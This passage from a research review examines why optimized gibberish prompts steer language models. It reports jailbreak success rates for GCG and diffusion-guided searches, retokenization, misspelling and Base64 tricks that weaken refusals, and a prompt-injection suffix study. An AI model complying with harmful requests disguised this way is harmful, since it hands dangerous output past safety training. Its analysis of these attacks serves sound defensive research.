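A real search does much better than random draws because strings that differ by one token tend to have related scores. It can therefore make one improvement, keep it and look for another. Its success depends on how many improvements are available from the current string, and requiring fluency reduces that number.

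To change "the dog is barking" to "the dogs are barking", a search that swaps one token at a time has to pass through "the dogs is barking" or "the dog are barking". If it rejects ungrammatical text, it can't make the change, even though both the original and the result are good English. The same thing happens with any phrase whose parts depend on each other, and with words made of several tokens.

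A 12-token string has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it by one token. If about 40 tokens are plausible at each position, only about 480 of those neighbours are fluent, and probably fewer, because a replacement has to fit the text on both sides. In the toy model, a string with $D$ neighbours scores higher than all of them with probability $1/(D+1)$. A search that accepts only improvements would get stuck at about one string in 480 if it had to stay fluent and about one in 600,000 if it didn't. Real scores aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

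People who design fluent searches have long treated this as a practical problem. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes several remedies from earlier work. BeamAttack keeps a number of candidates at once, including some that look worse now but may lead to more fluent text later. BESA uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context, and it uses annealing, which accepts some worse steps early in the search to escape dead ends. *FLRT* added insertions and deletions to the usual swaps. All of these methods give the search more routes without changing which strings count as fluent.

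Trying a better search can therefore separate the two claims. It will help if good readable strings exist and the original search fails to find them, but not if readable strings are worse because the best strings are unreadable.

### The term that the search leaves out

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning backwards from an outcome to its cause, shows what a fluency penalty does. Suppose a model has produced the output $y$, and we want to infer which input $x$ came before it. The answer depends on how likely $y$ is after $x$ and how common $x$ is overall.

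$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it can't affect the choice. An ordinary search lowers the token-forcing loss, so it maximizes the first term on the right and ignores the second. Fluent strings are so rare that a search ignoring $p(x)$ will almost never find one by chance.

The fluency penalty puts $p(x)$ back. For an input of $n$ tokens, average surprise is $-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x)$, so the penalized objective is

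$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\log p(x)$$

When $\lambda = n$, this has the same minimum as $-\log p(x \mid y)$, so the search is for the most probable input given the output. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to how common the input is. With 12 tokens and $\lambda = 1$, that weight is a twelfth of what Bayes' rule would give.

An invented example shows how differently these objectives can rank the same two strings. One 12-token string has a perplexity of 18,840 and makes the output 90% likely. Another has a perplexity of 40 and makes it 0.1% likely. An ordinary search ranks the first higher because it makes the output 900 times as likely. With $\lambda = 1$ the first still ranks slightly higher, with a penalized loss of 9.95 against 10.60, but with $\lambda = 2$ the second does. Under Bayes' rule, the second is about $10^{29}$ times as probable as the first given the output,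 because people and models very rarely write anything like the first.

Li and colleagues' investigator models were trained to predict prompts from answers, so they approximate $p(x \mid y)$ directly. This is one reason they can produce fluent prompts without searching through gibberish.

The amount of control lost by requiring a search to end in readable text depends on which fluent strings exist and whether the search can find them. Bayes' rule doesn't determine that amount.

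### What fluency costs different searches

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, searched for prompts that activate features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal state that tends to respond to one recognizable pattern, such as a particular word or topic. The paper considers whether a fluency penalty might help by smoothing out the objective and keeping the search from settling on gibberish that activates the feature only weakly.

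They ran GCG on 50 features, most of them hard for GCG, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Heavier penalties lowered activation across the whole set. According to human raters, a weight of 1 also didn't make the prompts show the patterns behind their features any more clearly. The lower activation could mean that the best readable prompts are weaker or that GCG has trouble finding them.

Other results in the same work show how much the outcome depends on the path the search takes. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation they had recorded on real text. Starting from text written by a language model led to better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. They had picked these two kinds of starting text because one had done best and the other worst in an earlier test,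 so the figure is better evidence that the starting point matters than that fluent starts help in general.

The comparison also included BEAST, which adds likely tokens one at a time. GCG reached the higher activation on 56% of 486 features and BEAST on 44%. The prompts were about the same length, so GCG could have used any string that BEAST used. Where GCG did worse, its search had missed better strings that were available to it.

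The paper's own method, ADAPT, begins with likely tokens, then swaps them more freely, and applies most of its fluency penalty late in the run. It beat GCG on 70% of the features. ADAPT also differs from GCG in several other ways, including how it keeps its candidates diverse, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty's timing alone. GCG's gradient shortlist is another weakness. Many of the language model's suggested swaps that raised the activation had a poor gradient ranking, so a search that relies on gradients will often miss natural replacements.

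A broader comparison favours unrestricted swapping. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 search methods the same computation limit on four open models, including Google's Gemma 4 from 2026. The methods that built up text from likely tokens generally ended with a higher token-forcing loss than those that swapped tokens freely. However, some of the methods that built up text stopped after using less than a tenth of the computation allowed, so they might have reached a lower loss if they had run longer.

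The best evidence that search is a large part of the problem comes from Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. Their search takes its replacements from a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps in a text by looking at the words on both sides. It can therefore revise any part of a prompt, while a method like BEAST only adds to the end. They tested it on 48 harmful requests, with the following results:

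| Target model | GCG success | Diffusion-guided success | Perplexity of the diffusion-guided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 85% | 78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 71% | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 98% | 105 |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 100% | 44 |

These perplexities are well within the range of real messages. For Llama 3 8B, 90% of ordinary user requests scored below 378. In every run on that model, the fluent prompts also made it produce the search's target, a short affirmative opening, word for word. The lowest loss averaged 0.073 for the fluent search and 0.288 for GCG, so GCG ended with worse strings even though it could use any token.

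The success rates exaggerate the difference. Turbal and colleagues limited each attack to an hour and stored the target models' weights at reduced precision, which seems to have hurt GCG badly, since it succeeded 25% of the time on the full-precision Llama 3 8B. Their method also kept running after its first success and picked the best of several prompts.

The number of possible strings also depends on length. The fluent prompts had 80 tokens, while GCG normally optimizes 20 and leaves the request itself unchanged. At a perplexity of 78, there can be up to $10^{151}$ prompts of 80 tokens, compared with $10^{94}$ strings of 20 unrestricted tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the fluent search may have had more strings to choose from. That is consistent with the counting argument, but it means the experiment doesn't show that fluent text works as well as gibberish of the same length.

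Removing the perplexity penalty raised the average perplexity on Llama 3 8B from 78 to 949. The paper reports success for that version only after a perplexity filter had rejected most of its prompts, so it remains unclear whether removing the penalty made the prompts more effective.

### Fewer tokens to choose from

If steering depends mainly on how many strings are available, shrinking the vocabulary should make it harder, and which tokens the vocabulary contains should matter little. We can check this against experiments by Geiping and colleagues, who restricted GCG to particular kinds of token and tried several tasks on Llama 2.

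In the refund task, a customer-service chatbot had instructions never to give refunds, and the search had to make it offer one in preset wording. The second task was to make the model repeat its hidden instructions, and the third was to make it write a fixed number. "Success" is the average overlap between the model's reply and the chosen text.

| Allowed tokens | Size of the set | Refund | Hidden instructions | Fixed number |
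|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (basic Latin letters, digits and symbols) | 25,420 | 91–100% | 69–90% | 100% |
| Words only | not given | 100% | – | – |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | – | 82% | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | – | 63% | – |
| Single characters | 94 | – | – | 31% |

Each percentage is for a single string that Geiping and colleagues chose to show, or is a range if they showed several. A high percentage proves that the set contains a working string, but a low one may only mean that the search failed to find one.

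The size of the search space doesn't easily explain the refund column. For a string of 64 tokens, the length of the main refund example, the non-alphabetic set still allows about $10^{205}$ possibilities, compared with $10^{282}$ for ASCII. In the toy model, this difference would lower the best score by only 15%. The drop from 100% for words to 9.75% for symbols looks more like an effect of what the tokens contain. The word-only string includes "bank", "Yes" and "glad", all pieces of the reply it was meant to produce, which can't be written with symbols. The word-only string is also much longer than the ASCII strings, so the extra length may have made up for the restriction to words.

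Aggregate figures exist only for the hidden-instructions task, where Geiping and colleagues plotted success for several token sets. In that task, the order is reversed. Non-alphabetic and non-Latin tokens did slightly better than ASCII, while English words did worse. Success also fell when they took brackets, dots and programming keywords out of the ASCII set. This removed less than 6% of the set's tokens but lowered success more than switching to a set of symbols one-sixteenth the size of the ASCII set.

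The two tasks differ in where the output comes from. The hidden instructions are already in the model's context, so the attack only has to trigger copying, and code-like punctuation seems well suited to that. The refund sentence has to come from the attack itself. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a string of only Chinese characters made the model return a chosen web address that doesn't resemble the string.

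The number of allowed tokens does appear to matter when it is very small. The search had difficulty with 64 invisible characters and with 48 tokens that print as stacked accent marks, and the 94 single characters produced only 31% overlap on the number task. Above a few hundred tokens, the kind of token seems to matter more than the number. But all of these strings are gibberish, even the word-only ones, whose words and word fragments are in no sensible order. The experiments vary which tokens are allowed, whereas fluency restricts how tokens may be combined. They therefore test the counting argument but don't measure how much requiring readable text hinders the search.

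### What counting can't explain

Suppose a model gave the same apology in response to every input with a perplexity above 1,000. A search could still choose from as many inputs as before and move among them as freely, but it would gain nothing from leaving ordinary text, because every input above that threshold would produce the same output.

The search-space explanation therefore also depends on the fact that real models respond very differently to different improbable strings. The toy model assumed this variation by giving gibberish the same spread of scores as fluent text. A large space and free movement help a search find the rare strings that work, but the reason any of them work must lie in the model.

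## Is the cause that models were never trained on such inputs?

Training rewards models only for predicting real text, so two models could predict ordinary English equally well and still make completely different predictions about what follows a row of brackets and word fragments. According to the untrained-region explanation, this is why improbable strings produce such varied responses, and why a search can find one for almost any target.

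### Two things training may have left out

The explanation has two versions. The first concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. Very little of that text looks like gibberish, so the model's behavior on gibberish is largely accidental.

The safety-training version of this explanation concerns the later, much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. On this view, the model can understand strange inputs but has learned to refuse only requests that look fairly normal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this "mismatched generalization". Its clearest example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary writing into long runs of letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, and it sometimes followed harmful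 ones that it refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the same messages, so it could not follow them. Mismatched generalization therefore requires an input strange enough to fall outside safety training but clear enough for the model to understand.

The two versions predict different results. If behavior on gibberish is an accident of pretraining, a threat should be as easy to elicit as a harmless fact. Control over the output should also keep increasing as strings get further from ordinary text, and the strings that work should have no recognizable connection to what they produce.

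If gibberish works because safety training didn't cover it, it should have an advantage over fluent text only for outputs that the model has learned to withhold, and no advantage in a model without safety training. The advantage should also disappear once the input becomes too strange for the model to understand.

### Forcing 800 sentences

The study that produced the moth sentence allows a partial test, because Cherepanova and Zou used both harmless and toxic targets. The targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, 200 first sentences of corporate e-mails and 200 toxic strings, such as threats and insults. For each target, they ran GCG for 1,000 rounds to find a 20-token prompt that would make the model write it. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna, all chat models from 2023. A prompt counted as successful only if the reply contained the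 exact target text.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | E-mails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |

Toxic strings were the easiest target outputs to elicit in all four models, although developers try to train chat models not to write them. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training may not extend to off-distribution prompts.

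If safety training had no effect on gibberish, a toxic sentence should be about as easy to force as a harmless one of the same length and predictability. Toxic strings were easier to force, so something else must account for the difference.

Target length is one possible explanation for the gap between toxic strings and Wikipedia sentences. The search succeeded 71% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 91% on Vicuna 7B for targets of up to 10 tokens, but less than 10% and 20% of the time for targets of more than 22 tokens. This decline is steep enough that a difference of a few tokens in average length could produce the whole gap. Cherepanova and Zou didn't compare targets of equal length across the four sources.

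The predictability of the target text may also affect how easily a model can be forced to produce it. Of the four sources, the toxic strings and the Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity and were the easiest to force. When the targets were random tokens, the success rate fell below 3%. However, Cherepanova and Zou found no clear relationship between perplexity and success among individual sentences, and four averages are too few to establish one.

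The comparison between model families also suggests that the target texts matter more than refusals do. Llama 2 7B was 26 percentage points harder to steer than Vicuna 7B on both toxic strings and Wikipedia sentences, so whatever protected Llama 2 wasn't specific to toxic content.

### Gibberish against a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also compared their prompts with the direct request "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. They measured the target's average surprise per token, so a lower number means more control.

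| Model | Prompt | Wikipedia | News headlines | E-mails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gibberish | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Request | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | Gibberish | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | Request | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 2.19 |
| Vicuna 7B | Gibberish | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | Request | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
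| Vicuna 13B | Gibberish | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna 13B | Request | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

On Llama 2, gibberish did better than the request in all eight comparisons. For Wikipedia sentences on the 7B model, the typical probability per token was 55% after gibberish (a surprise of 0.60) and 15% after the request. On Vicuna, the request did better in every comparison except toxic strings on the 7B model, or seven of eight.

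Llama 2's result is less strange than it looks, because the measure requires the target to come first. A chat model may answer the request with "Sure, here is the sentence" and then repeat it perfectly, which the measure penalizes heavily. If the model gives the target's first token a probability of one in a billion, that token adds about 1.4 to the average surprise of a 15-token sentence. Replies to the working gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou list usually start with the target, so suppressing the preamble may be part of what the search achieved.

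The results for toxic strings are the study's best evidence for the safety-training explanation. On both Llama 2 models, these strings were the hardest to obtain by asking but the easiest to obtain with gibberish. If they were merely shorter or more predictable, they should have been easier to obtain by either method. Asking presumably triggered refusals that the gibberish avoided. Running the same search on the original Llama 2, before any chat or safety training, would settle the matter, but Cherepanova and Zou didn't do this.

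Another of their experiments shows that fine-tuning can make gibberish prompts less effective even when the training data contains none. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books and searched for gibberish prompts that would make it produce each of 60 sentences about the books. The search succeeded for 36% of the sentences, compared with 66% in the original model. Fine-tuning a model to forget probably makes the content less likely after any prompt, whereas refusal depends on the model first recognizing a harmful request. This could explain why forgetting carried over to gibberish prompts and refusal apparently didn't.

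### Do refusals extend to strange inputs?

Forcing an exact string tests refusals indirectly. A more direct test is to take a harmful request that a model reliably refuses, make it look strange, and see whether the model still refuses.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split the text of each request into tokens in ways the standard tokenizer never would. This left every letter unchanged but produced token sequences unlike anything in the training data. With the standard split, OLMo 2 7B, an open chat model, gave no unsafe responses. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave an unsafe response on 23% of attempts, and this rose to 40% when a search chose the splits.

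So more than half of the effect required no search. As the safety-training version predicts, being off-distribution was enough to weaken refusals. Judging by simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state, random splits blurred both the topic of a request and the signal for refusing it, while the search weakened the refusal signal further without blurring the topic further.

Wolf and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to respond to unusual splits as it did to standard ones. The search still succeeded on 31.5% of harmful requests when they trained on only harmless prompts, but success fell to 2% when they added harmful prompts. The model could evidently learn to handle strange token sequences without learning to refuse harmful requests written in them, as mismatched generalization describes.

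Misspelling had a similar effect. With the standard tokenizer, eight random character substitutions raised the rate of unsafe responses from zero to 19.5%. This model's refusals weren't very robust even to text that a person could still read.

Other small models behaved quite differently. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests and six altered forms of each. An automated judge separated safe responses from failures to understand, though many tests count both as refusals. The table shows the results for the original requests and four of the altered forms.

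| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| With emoji | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Encoded in Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Harmful compliance fell as the text became harder to read. When the requests were encoded, 299 of the 343 responses that had been harmful in plain text became failures to understand, and only 34 became safe responses. Safety training had little chance to fail on these inputs because the models could no longer interpret the requests. This fits the requirement that the input remain understandable, but it also means that strangeness alone doesn't make a small model more compliant.

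The emoji result is harder to reconcile with mismatched generalization. These prompts were slightly odd but still readable, yet compliance didn't rise. Mistral 7B accounts for most of the harmful responses in the study, but it complied with 91% of the plain requests, so it had little safety training to bypass. Across the other four models, compliance fell from 5.8% with plain text to 0.7% with emoji. The emoji may not be the cause, since Maddula also reworded those requests as "How to" questions, which may be easier to recognize as harmful.

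Whether refusals extend to strange inputs therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of strangeness. Gibberish suffixes fit the safety-training version of this explanation well, because only the text around the harmful request is odd. The request itself stays in plain English, so the model easily understands what to do.

A gap in safety training can explain why a model fails to refuse, but three quarters of Cherepanova and Zou's targets were harmless, including the one about a moth. Developers don't train models to withhold facts about insects, so the ability to force an arbitrary sentence must have some other cause.

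### Random strings don't steer

The pretraining version does cover harmless sentences. Its main difficulty is that most gibberish does nothing useful.

Cherepanova and Zou measured the average surprise per token of different prompts on Llama 2 7B. It was 4.10 for natural prompts (a perplexity of about 60), 11.73 for optimized prompts (about 124,000), and 11.56 for strings of random tokens (about 105,000). The difference between the optimized prompts and the random strings is smaller than the variation within either group. Yet the random strings usually got only the reply that the message made no sense.

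Small changes also stopped most working prompts from working. Removing or replacing one token out of 20 broke over 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. A prompt with one token changed is still gibberish and about as improbable as before, so distance from the training data can't explain why the original worked.

These results rule out the claim that a model becomes easy to control whenever its input is off-distribution. They don't rule out the possibility that its responses to gibberish are arbitrary. Even if they were, a random string would almost never produce one particular sentence about a moth, and a small change to a string that did would probably stop it from working. To test this possibility, we have to look at how models respond to gibberish that nobody has optimized. Arbitrary behavior should produce a different response to every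 string, but models usually reply that the message makes no sense, and that reply is nearly the same each time.

### A default answer for unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers show a similar tendency. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training examples. The predictions usually moved towards a constant, which was close to the best answer that a network could give without seeing the input at all:

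$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For a classifier, the constant is how often each label occurred. If a network were trained on equal numbers of ten digits, its predictions would move towards 10% for each digit as the images became less recognizable.

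Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, one of which is closely related to unnatural sequences. They used gradients to alter images of handwritten digits to make a classifier mislabel them. The altered images were further from the training data than the originals, but the classifier's predictions were also further from the constant. Unfamiliar inputs usually weakened the signal inside the network, while optimized ones strengthened it. Random and optimized gibberish seem to differ in the same way, since random gibberish leads to a stock reply and optimized gibberish leads to a specific sentence.

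That study's evidence for text is weak. Only one of its eight datasets contained text, and it consisted of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews weren't in the training data. To make the difference larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Predictions on such reviews are likely to be less confident anyway, which alone could have moved them towards the constant.

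For a language model, the best prediction without any context is the overall frequency of each token in the training data. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how heavily models rely on it. They separated each prediction into two factors:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda}\; L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

The first factor is the token's overall frequency, and the second is what the context adds. Frequency has full weight at $\lambda = 1$ and none at $\lambda = 0$. In Llama 3.2 3B, $\lambda$ was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after the same phrase beginning "In the Louvre", which narrows down the next word much more.

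Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell quickly as the text went on. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages' tokens, $\lambda$ stayed high throughout. When they switched from one article to another midway, $\lambda$ jumped and then fell again. So the drift towards a constant answer does seem to occur in language models, at least when the context is uninformative.

The shuffled passages are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the next token in shuffled text is unpredictable. Relying on frequencies is therefore close to the best possible prediction and needn't be a fallback. The jump between articles is more convincing because the text on both sides is coherent. Neither experiment used anything as strange as GCG's strings, and both tested prediction of the next token in a document, whereas a chat model has to begin a reply.

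Chat models don't reply to gibberish with a list of common words, so their default must come from somewhere else, plausibly fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which depended on facts the model hadn't learned. When the correct answers to those unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions on other unfamiliar questions approached the same split.

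In a second task, they labeled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often the less familiar a new question was. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on how unfamiliar the question was. Developers can apparently choose how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. The questions were all in ordinary English, so it is only an inference that the standard reply to gibberish has a similar origin.

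The default isn't always reliable. In Maddula's tests, models often claimed to have decoded a Base64 message and then answered a question that the message didn't contain. Mistral 7B responded to three harmful requests with a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper airplane and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. The pretraining version predicts this kind of arbitrary behavior. However, unlike a string of random tokens on its own, each prompt told the model in plain English to decode the message and follow its instructions, which may have encouraged the model to invent some.

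### What is left of the pretraining version

Training didn't push models to treat all gibberish alike, and they don't, which makes it possible for rare strings to steer them. This part of the pretraining version of the explanation holds up, but its other predictions fit the evidence poorly. It predicts that control should keep growing as the input gets further from ordinary text, but in Thompson and colleagues' "dog" series, control levelled off when the text was still only moderately strange.

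Some of the strings also have a recognizable connection with their targets, even when they fail to produce them. For example, Cherepanova and Zou searched for a prompt that would make Vicuna 7B write "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza." The model instead attributed the album to "Russian post-hardcore band Glintshake" and added that it came out in 2019. The output differed from the target by a few words but was still an encyclopedia entry about a Russian album called Moskva. The prompt contained the fragments "Mosk", "Russian", "finishing" and "Studio". An arbitrary response to meaningless input would be unlikely to come so close, so the model was probably responding to those fragments much as it would in ordinary text.

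## Do unnatural sequences contain signals that models learned from real text?

According to the non-robust-feature explanation, successful strings generally work through learned patterns, as the fragments in the Moskva prompt seemed to. A search can pack these patterns more tightly when its output doesn't have to form sentences. The idea comes from research on images, where it is easier to test.

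### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Pixel changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a photograph of a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these changes alter patterns that do help to tell dogs from cats, even though people can't see them. Researchers had often attributed such mistakes to quirks of limited training data or to the enormous number of possible images.

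They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an opponent has made the most damaging change that the rules allow:

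$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and the infimum is the lowest value the product can take under those changes. A non-robust feature passes the first test, but under attack it indicates the wrong label on average.

Suppose ear shape and fine fur texture each give a value of +1 or −1 that matches the label 90% of the time, so both have a usefulness of 0.8. If an invisible change can reverse the texture in any picture but can't affect the ears, the texture's usefulness under attack falls to −1, while that of the ears stays at 0.8. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't favor ears over texture.

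Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real pictures by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They picked a class for each image, changed the image slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures.

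| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, the same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy in the last row means that the classifier learned a good deal from the tiny changes, and that the same patterns occur in ordinary pictures of the class named on the label.

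Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the patterns used by a classifier that resists small changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that resisted them fairly well too. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

### Accidents as well as features

The random-label result is weaker than it looks. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple linear classifier on the same altered images using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so some visible information had leaked into the altered images. With fixed wrong labels, its accuracy was 6.8%, worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain the 43.7% result.

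The formal definition also includes features that don't fit the idea behind it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part. The fixed-label experiment rules out this possibility too, because an attack on the mixture would change only the useless part, and the new classifier would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

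*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a model trained only on unaltered inputs with wrong labels can still do well on an ordinary test set. Wallace regards the experiment with altered images as a special case of learning from a model's errors. A trained model's errors presumably reveal some of what it has learned, so a second model may be able to learn from them even if the inputs haven't been deliberately changed.

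Some attacks on images don't use shared patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these changes, the second classifier learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on them was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% when the standard changes were used.

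Nakkiran also produced a fragile classifier from data with no fragile patterns. The classifier had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could still classify the images correctly after pixel changes of up to 0.9, but a network that had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every image after a change of 0.01. This result is closer to the untrained-region explanation, because the network's behavior near the training images was a side effect of how it fitted them.

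In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that attacks can exploit accidents and said they had never claimed otherwise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. Attacks on images can evidently have several causes, and the same may be true for text.

### From pixels to tokens

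Readers can see any change to the tokens in a text, whether it replaces "good" with "bad" or adds a suffix full of brackets. The definition of a robust feature allows visible changes, because the set of permitted changes, $\Delta(x)$, can be any set, such as all the ways to add 20 tokens. But someone who can add any 20 tokens can disrupt almost any feature that depends on words, so even "this review contains words of praise" would not count as robust. The distinction between robust and non-robust features works well for images because the changes are tiny, and much of it disappears when the changes are larger.

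The correct answer is also harder to keep fixed in text than in images. An invisible change to a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but adding words to a review can change the review's meaning. Open-ended output may have no correct answer to compare with, since no particular text should follow a row of brackets and word fragments.

Researchers can still test whether these strings work through patterns that the model learned from ordinary text. If they do, their pieces should relate to the output much as they do in real writing, and other models trained on similar text should respond to them too.

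### Shortcuts in the training data

Results from text classifiers match the image results most closely. Datasets often contain artifacts, patterns that predict the label only because of how people collected the data. For example, people asked to write a sentence that contradicts another may use "nobody" more often than usual. A classifier could then treat "nobody" as evidence of a contradiction without comparing the two sentences. This would work well on test data collected the same way, but anyone could reverse the classifier's answer by adding one word.

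Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers exposed such biases in classifiers trained on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. One trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where the second sentence did follow from the first. Another made a reading-comprehension model give the same violent answer to 72% of "why" questions, which helped the researchers identify simple rules such models had learned.

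Each of these models had learned one task from one dataset. *FlipJev* describes a similar weakness in Jev, a 2026 model that handles many tasks. It tests whether Jev obeyed the suffixes that changed its answers or merely reacted to particular words in them. Slight rewording should not stop Jev from following an instruction, but it may remove the words Jev was reacting to. The table shows how often altered versions of the suffixes turned a correct "yes" into "no" on new documents.

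| Version of the suffix | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| Without the word "question" | 4% |
| With the negative answer word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| Without the answer word | 0% |
| With the tokens shuffled | 0% |
| Answer word alone | 0% |

The row that changes "no" to "yes" doesn't help separate the two possibilities, because that change would also stop the effect if Jev were following a request to answer "no". Deleting "question" is more informative because the word contains no request, yet removing it nearly eliminated the effect.

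When the researchers told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, the number of changed answers rose from 122 to 155 out of 264. On five datasets where the suffixes kept a question-like form, it rose from 80 to 148 out of 150. The warning contained the words "question", "label" and "output", which apparently completed the pattern. After the researchers deleted "question" from three of these suffixes, the three changed no answers without the warning, but changed 30, 27 and 19 out of 30 with it.

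The same five suffixes had no effect when Jev had to choose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. Both questions were about the same document, so a model following an instruction in it should have changed both answers.

On the other four datasets, the warning reduced changed answers from 42 to 7 out of 114, so those suffixes may have worked partly as instructions. The suffixes also weren't typical gibberish, because the search built them mostly from about 110 words that the researchers had chosen for their connection with instructions and answers. Since Jev is a closed model, outsiders can't check whether its training data contained the patterns it reacts to.

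### Which tokens do the work

The connection to real text is easier to examine when both the model and its training data are open. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took passages from Wikipedia, let Pythia-6.9B continue them, and then searched for ten-token gibberish prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They left out passages that the model seemed to have memorized. Their main analysis covers 208 such prompts, with continuations of about eight tokens.

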